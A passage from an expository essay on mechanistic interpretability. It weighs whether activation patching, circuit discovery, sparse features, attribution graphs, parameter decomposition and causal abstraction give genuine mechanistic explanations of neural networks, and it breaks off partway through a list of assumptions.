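Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified this problem and called the two directions "disconnected" and "dormant". They demonstrated it on a task in which a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction whose patching has the desired effect on the output. In an MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although an earlier analysis of the task had found that this layer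 contributed almost nothing.

MLP layers are especially prone to this because many directions in their hidden activations don't affect the output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, that encoded the same information about names. Further experiments supported its role.

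In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network supports the first objection. The direction along $h_1$ fits the definition of an illusion exactly, but $h_1$ is a real working part of the network. The patch was misleading about which property $h_1$ contributes to the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that such a case can be described as two directions whose effects normally cancel. That description is correct here, because $h_1$ falls by 1 and $h_2$ rises by 1 between the two inputs.

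They then argue from plausibility. Their results imply that nearly every MLP layer between two parts that communicate a feature contains such a cancelling pair, and they doubt that the model actually uses all these pairs. That doubt seems reasonable, but each case has to be checked separately. A good first check is to patch the whole layer as well. If patching the whole layer has no effect but patching one direction in it has a large effect, the researcher has found either a cancellation or a dormant pathway, and she needs to find out what the direction does in ordinary runs.

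*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later cites the result as evidence that a network can score well as a match for an algorithm it does not implement, if the search for directions is flexible enough.

### Where a fact is and where editing works

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to look for where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then changed the model's answers about that fact by editing the weights there. A successful edit does not by itself confirm that the fact was stored in that place.

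*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges this inference, which it notes is common in the field. Edits of this kind can succeed in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored. A successful edit doesn't show that the edited location was the only one that would have worked, or the best one, or that editing works better where the evidence for the location is stronger.

The arithmetic of the edit suggests why. A rank-one edit replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + \mathbf{u}\mathbf{k}^{\top}$, which changes the layer's output on activations $\mathbf{a}$ by $(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{k}$ matches the activations that "Eiffel Tower" produces, the layer adds $\mathbf{u}$ whenever the tower is mentioned, and $\mathbf{u}$ can push the model towards "Rome". This calculation holds whether or not $W$ contained the old fact. Makelov and colleagues showed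 that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, so an edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

The small network can also be edited in the wrong place. An engineer who wants it to treat the first pair as always matching can set the weights that lead out of $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero. The edit works perfectly, but it changes the second hidden layer's formulas, and the first hidden layer still compares $x_1$ with $x_2$.

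According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the size of a part's effect is well defined because the researcher fully specifies the network and the intervention. But the size of the effect can't establish that the mechanism is located in that part if other pathways could produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues add that edits often stop working when someone rephrases the question. They consider this predictable, because an experiment on one set of prompts supports claims about other prompts only under assumptions that researchers seldom state or check.

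### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some recent language models, called latent reasoning models, do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Before answering, they feed their own activations back in as input for several steps, called latent thoughts. Nobody can read latent thoughts directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them. In the models Coconut and CODI, they found, respectively, what looked like a search through several possible paths at once and numbers that matched the intermediate results of a calculation, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

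In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested these interpretations with controls. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small to follow links in a graph and to solve school arithmetic problems. One control, the pause model, was trained on Coconut's schedule but received fixed learned inputs instead of its own activations. It showed the same search-like pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback of activations but had a disturbed training schedule showed the reverse pattern. In arithmetic, the pause model's thoughts matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

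These controls show that the patterns don't depend on the feedback that was supposed to produce them, but Coconut could still be using its thoughts, since two models could share a pattern that only one of them uses. So Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
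| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's search-like pattern appeared on the graph task, where removing the thoughts made almost no difference. In arithmetic, removing them made Coconut much less accurate but improved the disturbed version, so a model can use internal states that make its answers worse.

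Other parts of the model may compensate for the missing thoughts, so the ablation can't show that the thoughts do nothing when present. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran each model on a different problem and patched in activations from the original one. On the graph task, patching the thoughts did nothing to restore the original answer. On arithmetic, in Coconut, its disturbed version and CODI, patching all the thoughts together restored the original answer better than patching anything else.

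Aswal and colleagues argue, however, that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, even on the graph task. They found the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive and multiplied the activations along them by up to 100. At high strengths, this changed many answers in Coconut and the pause model. This shows that the thoughts could influence the answer, but it is poor evidence about ordinary runs, because activations this large fail the matching requirement of Craver and colleagues. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions may push a model outside its normal operation.

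Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied the same two kinds of model one step at a time. They set one of six thoughts to zero and counted how many answers changed. For several of the models, around 10 to 20% or more of arithmetic answers changed, but mostly less than 10% of commonsense answers did. In several cases, zeroing a middle thought changed the most answers. They also stopped the models early and made them answer. After a few steps, the models could already answer most of the commonsense questions they were able to solve, while the number of arithmetic problems they could solve often kept rising until the last step. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish the step at which an answer becomes readable from the steps on which the final answer depends.

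### What better experiments can repair

Several of these failures are ordinary failures of evidence, and fixing them does not require a new theory of explanation. A probe can succeed even on a random network, so its result needs a null test. A claim that the network uses the information a probe finds needs support from an intervention. If an ablation triggers a backup, the researcher needs to repeat it with the backup held at its ordinary value.

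Researchers can also correct for chance and selective checking. Asiaee gives a bound on the number of tests a researcher needs. To estimate an average patching score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, she needs 738 randomly chosen tests. To get within 0.01, she needs 18,445. These numbers hold only if she fixes them in advance. If she checks the results as she goes and stops when she likes them, she needs the wider error margins that Asiaee also provides. She must also state which interventions she is averaging over, because an explanation may hold under patches that swap a tenth of its variables but fail under patches that swap half.

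Other failures persist however many tests the researcher runs, because she doesn't know what to intervene on. In the small networks, each repair depended on knowing the right variables. The researcher had to change $h_1 - h_2$ without changing $h_1 + h_2$ to find out that the network ignores which number is larger. She could expose the backup only because she knew that $B$ was there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes, about its own example of two pathways, that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates in a large network, where a pathway may matter only in some contexts.

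Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't show which is which, but testing them with a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, she can't tell from those texts which of the two a direction represents. She can fix this by collecting texts in which they vary separately, but only once she suspects that the direction might represent topic.

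The causal-network view has the same difficulty in choosing variables. Under the component requirement, an explanation must also give each component's role, and the experiments on latent thoughts show that the role can remain unknown after a component has been found. In arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions that Aswal and colleagues had found lowered every model's accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The sensitive directions matter, but Aswal and colleagues don't know what these directions represent.

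## Whether circuits and features are components

Some of the best-known results in the field do assign roles to the parts they find. Whether those parts are components in the mechanists' sense depends on four questions:

1. Can a researcher pick out the part without referring to the behaviour it is supposed to explain?
2. Does the explanation describe what the part does?
3. Can a researcher change the part without changing the other parts?
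4. Do the parts together account for the behaviour?

A part defined as "whatever makes the model answer Mary" can't explain why the model answers Mary, so researchers need a way to identify the part that doesn't depend on that answer. The questions about describing a part and changing it without changing others come from Woodward's conditions. The last question is needed because a list of real components can still omit most of what happens between input and output.

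### Finding the other name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, which Makelov and colleagues later used, is called indirect object identification because the correct answer, Mary, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues studied the model's 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. At each word, a head assigns weights to the words so far and copies information mainly from those with high weights.

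The model gives every possible next word a score. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and it scored higher in 99.3% of them. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues patched one connection at a time, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They worked backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven classes.

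| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Use that information to record the same position by a second route |
| S-inhibition | Carry the record to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
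| Name mover | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The record mostly points to a position in the sentence. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with a different position, the score difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patches that changed the name but kept the position had less than 8% of that effect.

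Heads are part of the model's design, so anyone can pick one out without mentioning Mary and John. Wang and colleagues also tested some of the heads' activities outside the task. They passed names through the weights of each name mover and found the same name among its top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The duplicate token heads also detected repeats in random sequences.

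But the descriptions have gaps. Wang and colleagues didn't know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they didn't explain the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the score difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. This still counts as changing one part without changing the others, because the backup heads keep their weights and so apply the same rules as before to different inputs. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had produced the backups, but McGrath and colleagues later showed that compensation can arise without dropout.

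To check whether the 26 heads account for the behaviour, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average. The score difference was then 87% of the original. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the original 3.56, even though the researchers knew those heads were involved. Matching the model's performance is therefore poor evidence that a list of heads is complete.

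They devised a harder test, based on the idea that if the circuit contains everything that matters, removing some of its heads should do the same damage to the circuit on its own as to the whole model. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some where the two results differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an interpretation of them.

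The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, it should struggle when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk away, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead didn't cause this increase. They admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

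Later results are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues found consistent circuits for the task across several sizes of another model, Pythia. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium about 78% of the heads in the circuit also served a task about the colours of objects, which suggests that the heads are more than products of one experiment. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the original circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Franco and colleagues reported in 2026 that different sentence templates produce different circuits. They also reported that one name mover can carry entirely different internal signals while still moving names, so "moves names" describes that head's activity correctly but coarsely.

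### Addition on a circle

A small network trained for a single task is easier to analyse. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112. After 112 the count starts again at 0, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those sums, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

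The network's method is to turn numbers into angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The input weights convert $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which is a point on a circle, and they do the same for $b$. The attention heads and the hidden units then combine the two points:

$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$

$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$

Adding the numbers has become adding the angles. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

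$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At $k = 14$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one short of a full turn of 113. The network therefore adds up the waves for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

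Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing or removing parts of the calculation and measuring the resulting error, or loss. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas for waves of one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
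| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network does slightly better when researchers remove everything except the waves, so the account covers nearly everything that helps it add. The account's components are the five frequencies, none of which is a single unit. Frequency 14, for example, has 44 hidden units, whose weights to the output carry only the sine and cosine of that frequency. A researcher can therefore delete one wave and leave the other four in place. She can also find the frequencies from the weights alone, before measuring any behaviour, although she has to think of looking for waves.

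The account is weakest on the multiplications. A single ReLU unit can't multiply two numbers, and Nanda and colleagues mostly show that wave formulas fit the hidden units' values, without deriving the products from the weights. A strict mechanist could ask for that derivation. Even so, this case comes closer to meeting the component requirement than anything known about a full-sized language model.

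It doesn't follow that every network adds this way. Zhong and colleagues found a second method in 2023 and named the two methods "clock" and "pizza". A pizza network takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. By the ordinary rules for sums of sines and cosines, this midpoint is

$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$

The midpoint's direction depends on $a+b$, but its distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. The score for an answer $c$ is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 4, a wave of frequency 14 shrinks to 1.4% of its full height, because the two points are almost opposite each other, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. In a clock network the height doesn't depend on $a-b$, so a researcher can tell the two methods apart by measuring whether the height changes with $a-b$.

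*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how varied the findings became. Changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a different mechanism, and networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers did. The paper nevertheless argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that adds numbers presented as images. Even if the networks share an algorithm, an explanation of a particular network still has to specify how that network gets from $a$ and $b$ to their sum.

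### Superposition

In the adding network, each frequency had hidden units that were mostly dedicated to it. But a language model has to represent far more properties than it has units in a layer. Many researchers think it does this by *superposition*, which means storing properties along overlapping directions.

A toy network with two hidden units can store five properties this way. Give the properties directions $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_5$, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. When property 1 is present, the hidden units hold $\mathbf{v}_1 = (1, 0)$. When several are present, the units hold the sum of their directions, $\mathbf{h}$. The output for property $i$ is

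$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\dfrac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} - 0.31}{0.69}\right)$

If only property 1 is present, the products $\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}$ are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The subtraction and the ReLU turn all but the first into 0, so the network correctly outputs only property 1. The same holds for each of the other properties when it is present alone. But if properties 1 and 3 are both present, the hidden units hold (0.191, 0.588), and the output contains only property 2, at a strength of 0.45. Superposition works well only if the properties rarely occur together.

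The hidden units are the wrong parts for explaining this network. If a researcher sets the first unit to 0, the network can no longer detect property 1, and when only property 2 is present, it outputs 0.86 for property 2 but also 0.36 for property 3. The five directions are better candidates, since each stands for one property. But they overlap, so changing one disturbs the others. For example, adding $\mathbf{v}_1$ to the hidden activations raises the reading along $\mathbf{v}_2$ by 0.309. The final ReLU often, but not always, hides the disturbance.

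Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover such directions from a real model, describing each activation with as few features as possible. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. The survey also covers the method's known failures, which include duplicated features, features that split into several narrower ones, and sets of features that change when someone repeats the training from a different random start. The last failure makes it harder to call the features components, because the set varies even when the experimenter's settings stay the same.

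### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on tracing chains of features through a language model. They trained a *replacement model*, which uses learned features in place of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. An *attribution graph* shows, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.

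One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, lead to the answer "Austin". The Texas features represent a step that the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers replaced them with California features inside the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

The features come from training on general text, so nobody has to define them by the behaviour under study. The researchers describe them using the texts that activate them and their effects on the output, and group similar features by hand. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that the Texas features do roughly what their label suggests.

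The graphs account less well for the whole behaviour. The replacement model only approximates the original, and the best replacement for the researchers' smaller test model predicted the same next word as that model about half the time. To make a graph match the original on a given prompt, the researchers add *error terms*, which supply the difference between the replacement's output and the original's. Error terms affect later steps but have no inputs that would explain them.

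The thirteen-unit network shows how much an error term can hide. Suppose someone replaces its hidden layers with two features, one for "the first pair differs" and one for "the second pair differs", and each adds 0.01 to the output. The replacement correctly gives 0.01 on (1,0,0,0). On (1,0,1,0), it gives 0.02 but the network gives 0, so the graph needs an error term of −0.02. The total is then correct, but only because the error term accounts for the comparison between the pairs, which is the point of the task.

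The method also holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John could show information passing from "Mary" to the output, but it couldn't show why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Most of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found controls which name the name movers attend to. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge both limits and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

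### Dividing the weights

Error terms arise because features only approximate the model's activations. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid them by dividing up the weights. They write a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$W = \sum_i \mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$

Each piece has the same form as a rank-one edit, with $\mathbf{v}_i$ as the direction it responds to and $\mathbf{u}_i$ as the direction it adds. Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method also trains the pieces so that as few as possible are needed for each input and removing the others leaves the output unchanged. For every piece, a small extra network estimates how far it can be shrunk on the current input without changing the output. Training then shrinks the piece by a random amount within that limit and checks whether the output stays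 the same.

Two pieces would be enough to reproduce the weights of the pentagon network's first layer, but nearly every input would then need both. The method instead finds five pieces, one for each property, and an input with a single property needs only one of them.

In a variant, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an extra layer that passes the two hidden activations on unchanged. The method divided this layer into two pieces, both necessary for every input. Pieces that always work together count as one mechanism, so the two pieces form a single copying operation. Describing the layer feature by feature would have given five separate copying steps.

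Parameter decomposition does well at picking out parts independently, since it starts from the weights and the training data, without reference to a particular behaviour. The parts add up to the original weights, so nothing is left over, but the same is true of a list of the weights. The parts are better candidates for components than the weights in that list because only a few parts matter on any one input.

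Unlike single weights, the pieces can pass the stricter rule for components discussed earlier, since each one's contribution varies with the input. Their activities can be described exactly in arithmetic, but someone still has to work out what $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ stand for. The 2025 experiments also used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they show that the method can recover known parts, but not whether a large language model has such parts.

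### Different circuits, perhaps the same mechanism

Researchers now often search for circuits automatically. An algorithm tests connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal would change the output by more than a set amount. Two searches may return different circuits, and a natural conclusion is that the network uses two mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference on a simple copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

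The circuits for rare and common words differed. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either, while two from different bands shared 36.6%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The low overlap within a band is more striking, because repeating the search with fresh examples produced a largely different circuit.

These differences in structure reflected little difference in what the circuits computed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one condition to the core that all conditions shared, those connections helped on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. A larger core of connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from one band also worked when patched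 into runs on another.

A search that can't detect real differences would give the same result, so they ran a control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different parts for each rule. The procedure detected that difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task. Still, they could have missed very small effects, and they didn't examine individual features or positions in the sequence. Copying is also an unusually uniform task. Franco and colleagues, who changed the structure of the sentences instead of the words, did find different internal signals.

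Of the connections specific to a single band, only 1 or 2% turned up in all three searches, which counts against treating the output of one search as a list of components. The connections that turned up reliably give the mechanist some support. Between 85 and 100% of the known copying mechanism, in which previous token heads work with induction heads, belonged to the core that all conditions shared. The stable connections were largely those whose function researchers could already describe.

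The study also found a flaw in how researchers score circuits. Many tests keep all the outgoing connections of every part of the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from such a test, so it supports their choice of heads more than their account of how the heads connect.

### Can networks be decomposed at all?

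All these projects assume that a network has parts to find. Joachim Stein, a philosopher at the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities and the University of Tübingen, challenges the assumption in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, a talk he gave in Salzburg in September 2026. The abstract is public, but the academy's project page, *Complexity Reduction, Explainability, and Interpretability (KEI)*, lists no paper with that title. His argument runs roughly as follows:

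1. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts, identifies what each part does and shows how their interactions produce the behaviour.
2. Several philosophers have argued that systems with a complex structure resist such division.
3. Neural networks appear to have that kind of structure.
4. So either networks are less complex than they appear, or the field's results are not mechanistic explanations.

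Stein holds that empirical evidence counts against the first option and that case studies of central examples support the second. If he is right, Ayonrinde and Jaburi have defined the field by a kind of explanation that its best-known work doesn't provide. The abstract doesn't identify the evidence or the cases, so nobody can yet check whether the adding network is one of those cases.

A related paper gives some idea of what he means by complexity. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) discuss three properties of complex systems: small differences at the start have large effects later, effects feed back on their causes, and what a part does depends on its context. They argue that these properties make the *training* of networks hard to understand. That doesn't settle whether the trained network has separable parts, because its weights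 no longer change and, in the networks discussed here, no activation feeds back to an earlier layer while the network processes a word.

Dependence on context is a bigger problem for the trained network. Backup heads do more when the name movers fail, and a property in the pentagon network can vanish when another is also present. Wang and colleagues also found uninterpretable sets of heads, as one would expect if heads don't divide the work cleanly. On the strictest reading of the component requirement, which allows no large unexplained remainder, Stein's conclusion seems right about their circuit.

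The best reply is that decomposability comes in degrees, as Kästner and Crook hold, and that the parts don't have to be units an engineer would recognise. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers, and conclude that researchers need better ways of dividing them. The adding network shows that this can work. Dividing its 128-number input representations by frequency gives five parts that barely interact, whereas dividing them one number at a time would give parts with no clear job. The network is a counterexample to any claim that complexity rules out mechanistic explanation for neural networks in general.

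Stein could answer that a one-layer network trained to add is not complex in the relevant sense. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a single circuit solves their task and that larger models use more circuits, and larger ones. Stein could add that a defender who may always propose new units can never be proved wrong. That objection would be fair if any set of units were acceptable, but the four questions exclude most sets. The five frequencies passed demanding tests, while the 26 heads failed one. For a large language model, the defender's reply shows only that there are other divisions to try after heads and neurons have failed.

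AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises a different worry, that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. This objection would stand even if Stein were wrong, because a system can have perfectly separate parts and still have too many of them. It applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. Wang and colleagues' circuit for one behaviour fits in a seven-row table, and its main fault is that it leaves out much of the model's work.

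## When an algorithm counts as what a network computes

Researchers who don't know how to divide a network into parts can start by writing down a short algorithm that would produce the behaviour. They then look inside the network for something that acts like each of the algorithm's variables. If they find it, those variables are the components, and the algorithm describes what each one does and how they fit together. Researchers use patching experiments to determine whether the network follows the algorithm.

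Causal abstraction is the theory behind this procedure. It looks like a good compromise between the component requirement and the causal-network view, because it identifies components using only causal evidence. Its weakness is the step that connects the algorithm's variables with the network's activations.

### Two routes to the same values

Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition for a match as

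$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model (the network), $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model (the algorithm), and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with an intervention $i$ in place. "Run" gives the values of all a model's variables when it runs. The map $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

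A researcher can get a list of values for the algorithm's variables in two ways. She can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it. The condition holds if both methods give the same list for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

For the thirteen-unit network and its three-variable algorithm, $\tau$ copies the four inputs. It sets $B_1$ ("$x_1$ equals $x_2$") to 1 if $h_1 = h_2$ and to 0 otherwise, and it sets $B_2$ ("$x_3$ equals $x_4$") in the same way from $h_3$ and $h_4$. It sets $C$ to 1 if $y$ is at most 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any abstraction of this kind comes from three operations, and this one uses all three. It drops some variables (the second hidden layer), merges others ($h_1$ with $h_2$, and $h_3$ with $h_4$), and merges values, since (1,0) and (0,1) both become $B_1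 = 0$.

We can test this on the patch from the first section, which sets $h_1$ to 1 and $h_2$ to 0 on the input (0,0,0,0). The network gives $y = 0.01$, and translating this run into the algorithm's variables gives $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$ and $C = 0$. We then translate the patch itself, which becomes "set $B_1$ to 0", and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm computes $B_2 = 1$ from the inputs and $C = 0$ because $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ, so the two lists of values agree. In ordinary runs, each pair of hidden units takes only the values (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Each pair can be set to one of these three or left alone, so the sixteen inputs give $16 \times 4 \times 4 = 256$ runs to check. The lists agree in all of them.

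They would not agree for every number a researcher could write into the units. If she sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 5 on the input (0,0,0,0), the two are equal, so $B_1$ should be 1 and the answer should be yes. But $p$ is now 10, and $y = 10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, which means no. The definition allows $\tau$ and $\omega$ to be undefined in such cases, so the match covers only swaps of values that the network actually produces.

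*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. To show that, researchers use a stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, in which each of those variables has its own group of network variables and no two groups overlap. This relation makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ together a component.

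Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each concept. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues looked for such groups in a network that had learned a harder version of the puzzle, and found none until they rotated the space of activations. A rotation describes the same activations in new coordinates, for example by replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and loses no information. *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise treats the assumption that each concept has its own units as too strong for deep networks.

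Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if someone can translate the network's variables into new ones without losing information, and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. Their definition doesn't specify which translations to allow.

### One computation, two sets of causes

A translation can change which variables are causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this by dividing up the matching-pairs algorithm differently. Let $D_1$, like $B_1$, be 1 if the first pair matches. Let $D_2$ be the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs, and let the output $C$ copy $D_2$. Each state of the old variables corresponds to exactly one state of the new ones.

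| $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The new variables determine $B_2$, which is 1 exactly when $D_1$ equals $D_2$, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But they imply different causes. In the old description, changing $B_1$ flips the output, so the first comparison is one of the output's causes. In the new one, no arrow leads from $D_1$ to anything, so setting $D_1$ changes no other variable.

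They disagree because they hold different things fixed. Changing $B_1$ leaves $B_2$ as it was, whereas changing $D_1$ and leaving $D_2$ as it was means changing both $B_1$ and $B_2$, as the table shows. Both claims are true of the thirteen-unit network. Patching one pair of hidden units flips the answer, but patching both pairs to their opposite values doesn't. Whether the first comparison causes the output therefore depends on what else is held fixed.

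An intervention that is simple in one description can be complicated in the other. Setting $B_1$ to 0 in the new description requires setting $D_1$ to 0 and giving $D_2$ a new rule, under which it is 1 exactly when $x_3$ and $x_4$ differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept such rule changes as interventions if they combine as ordinary interventions do. For instance, changes to two different variables must give the same result in either order.

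A mechanist will want to say that there are facts about the network that favour the old description, and causal tests can support this claim if variables have to be groups of units. The most obvious place to look for the new variables is the second hidden layer, where the third unit holds $p$ (a candidate for $D_1$) and the first two units show whether $p$ and $q$ differ (a candidate for $D_2$). On the input (0,0,1,0), the network outputs no. If $D_1$ has no effect, changing the third unit from 0 to 1 should not change the output. But $y$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.99 - 0.99) = 0$, and the output changes to yes.

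An engineer could also build a network the other way round, with one unit for $D_1$ and another for $D_2$, neither of which affects the output. Most people would deny that this network reaches its answer by comparing the results of the two comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that this intuition is strong, but if every translation is allowed, the network implements that algorithm too.

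### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this freedom goes. With no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a set that someone could list one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
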